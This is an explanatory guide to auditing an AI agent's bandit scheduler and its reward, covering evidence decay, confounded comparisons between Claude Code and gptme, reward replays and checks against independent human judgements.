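Before an audit, it is worth checking that the agent has kept its evidence and acts on it. *The bandit that forgot every reward* (Bob, 2026) describes a separate bandit that chose which software and model to run. One option had 261 sessions on record, but the bandit's belief about it was only Beta(1.26, 1.15), equivalent to less than half a session of evidence. After each session, the bandit had reduced the evidence for every option by 1%, including those it had not used. Bob changed this so that only the option just used loses evidence. The drawback is that the bandit stays just as confident about an option it hasn't tried for months, even if the option has changed.

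An agent can also have sound estimates and not act on them. *Why Agents Plateau* (Bob, 2026) reports that code made up 62% of sessions in one week of March, although it had ranked last or nearly last in the estimates from 3 and 4 March. Other scheduling rules may have caused this mismatch, and regrading the sessions wouldn't fix it.

1. *Inspect the spread of the estimates.* Compare it with the spread that chance would produce, which is about s/√n for n sessions per category with standard deviation s. With 128 sessions per category and s = 0.2, that is about 0.018. Bob gave the spread of the six flattened estimates as 0.0177, although the listed values are even closer together. A spread this small suggests a coarse reward or a subtraction that removes the differences, unless the categories really are equal. A wide spread isn't proof of good learning. In the replay of 737 sessions, the all-or-nothing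 reward had the widest spread of the three rewards tested, mainly because one category was far below the rest.

2. *Compare variation within and between categories.* The six averages listed in April have a standard deviation of about 0.07, weighted by their numbers of sessions. If scores within each category have a standard deviation of 0.2, the category explains only about a tenth of the variance. Large differences within categories suggest coarse options, although luck and noisy grading can produce them too. If scores hardly vary at all but the work clearly does, the reward is probably too coarse.

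3. *Split a category and re-estimate.* Use something the agent knows before it chooses, such as the type of task or the model it will use. Bob (2026), in *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation*, compared two programs for running sessions. Claude Code averaged 0.615 and gptme 0.553. But Claude Code had used Opus, a stronger and more expensive model, in 63% of its sessions, while gptme had mostly used cheap models. In sessions that used the Sonnet model, gptme was ahead, 0.588 to 0.555. A difference that persists in new sessions points to coarse options. Small groups often differ by chance. With 20 sessions in each and a standard deviation of 0.2, two equal groups will differ by more than 0.12 about one time in 20, and 11 groups make 55 pairs to compare.

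4. *Change the mix of members.* If Claude Code had used only Sonnet, its average would have been 0.555, almost the same as gptme's 0.553. An option whose rank depends on its mix is too coarse, even if the agent's own choices keep confirming that rank. The log can't show how gptme would do with Opus, because it lists no such sessions, and evaluation from logged choices always has this limit. It is better to assign members at random for a while. This also guards against differences in the tasks, which may explain some of gptme's lead on Sonnet.

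5. *Replay with another reward.* Keep the sessions the same and change only how the software scores them. If options that were tied now separate, the old reward may have been too coarse. If two options swap places, at least one of the rewards ranks them wrongly, but the replay can't show which. In the replay of 200 sessions, infrastructure scored 0.771 when any output counted and 0.390 with graded rewards, which moved it from second place to last. Bob took the low score as real, but the grader repaired that same day put infrastructure first. A replay also can't show what the agent would have chosen under the new reward, or whether those choices would have been better.

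6. *Check a sample against independent judgements of value.* Choose sessions from every category and from both ends of the reward scale, and have people judge them without seeing the scores. For code, *benchmarking real work* suggests asking the people who maintain a project whether they would accept a change, or which of two changes is better. If the reward picks the better of two sessions 80% of the time, about 20 pairs are enough to distinguish it from a coin toss, at the same power and significance level as before. If it is right only 60% of the time, the check takes nearly 200 pairs.

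The judgements must be independent of the reward. Bob (2026), in *Five Months of Data*, found a correlation of 0.939 between reward and the number of results, and took this as evidence that the reward measures quality. But the software calculates the reward mainly from the number of results, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. A second language model that reads the same journal may also share the first one's biases.

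If sessions with the same reward differ greatly in value, the reward is too coarse. *818 Sessions Penalized for Doing Nothing Wrong* (2026) describes monitoring sessions that checked for problems, correctly found none, and scored 0.25, the same as sessions that tried to produce something and failed. The fix raised the score for a clean check to 0.35. The fault probably affected fewer sessions than the title suggests. The 818 shortest sessions averaged 0.14 and the lowest possible score was 0.10, so at most about 27% of them could have scored 0.25 or more.

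If the judges consistently prefer sessions with lower rewards, the reward is wrong. Reading the grader's reasons can help. *We Found Our LLM Judge Was Grading Based on Goals, Not Quality* reports that the grader criticized 13 of 15 low-scoring gptme sessions for not advancing revenue goals, and 8 of 15 high-scoring Claude Code sessions for the same reason. These groups differ in both agent and score, and low scores naturally come with more criticism, so it would have been better to compare sessions with similar scores. Whether the reward is wrong also depends on what the designer wants. Counting revenue goals makes sense for choosing the most useful work, but not for judging how well the agent did a maintenance task.

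If the reward agrees with the judges session by session but the agent still misses good work, the options are probably too coarse. If so, changing the reward won't help. The designer should make the good kind of work a separate option and check that the agent chooses it more often.
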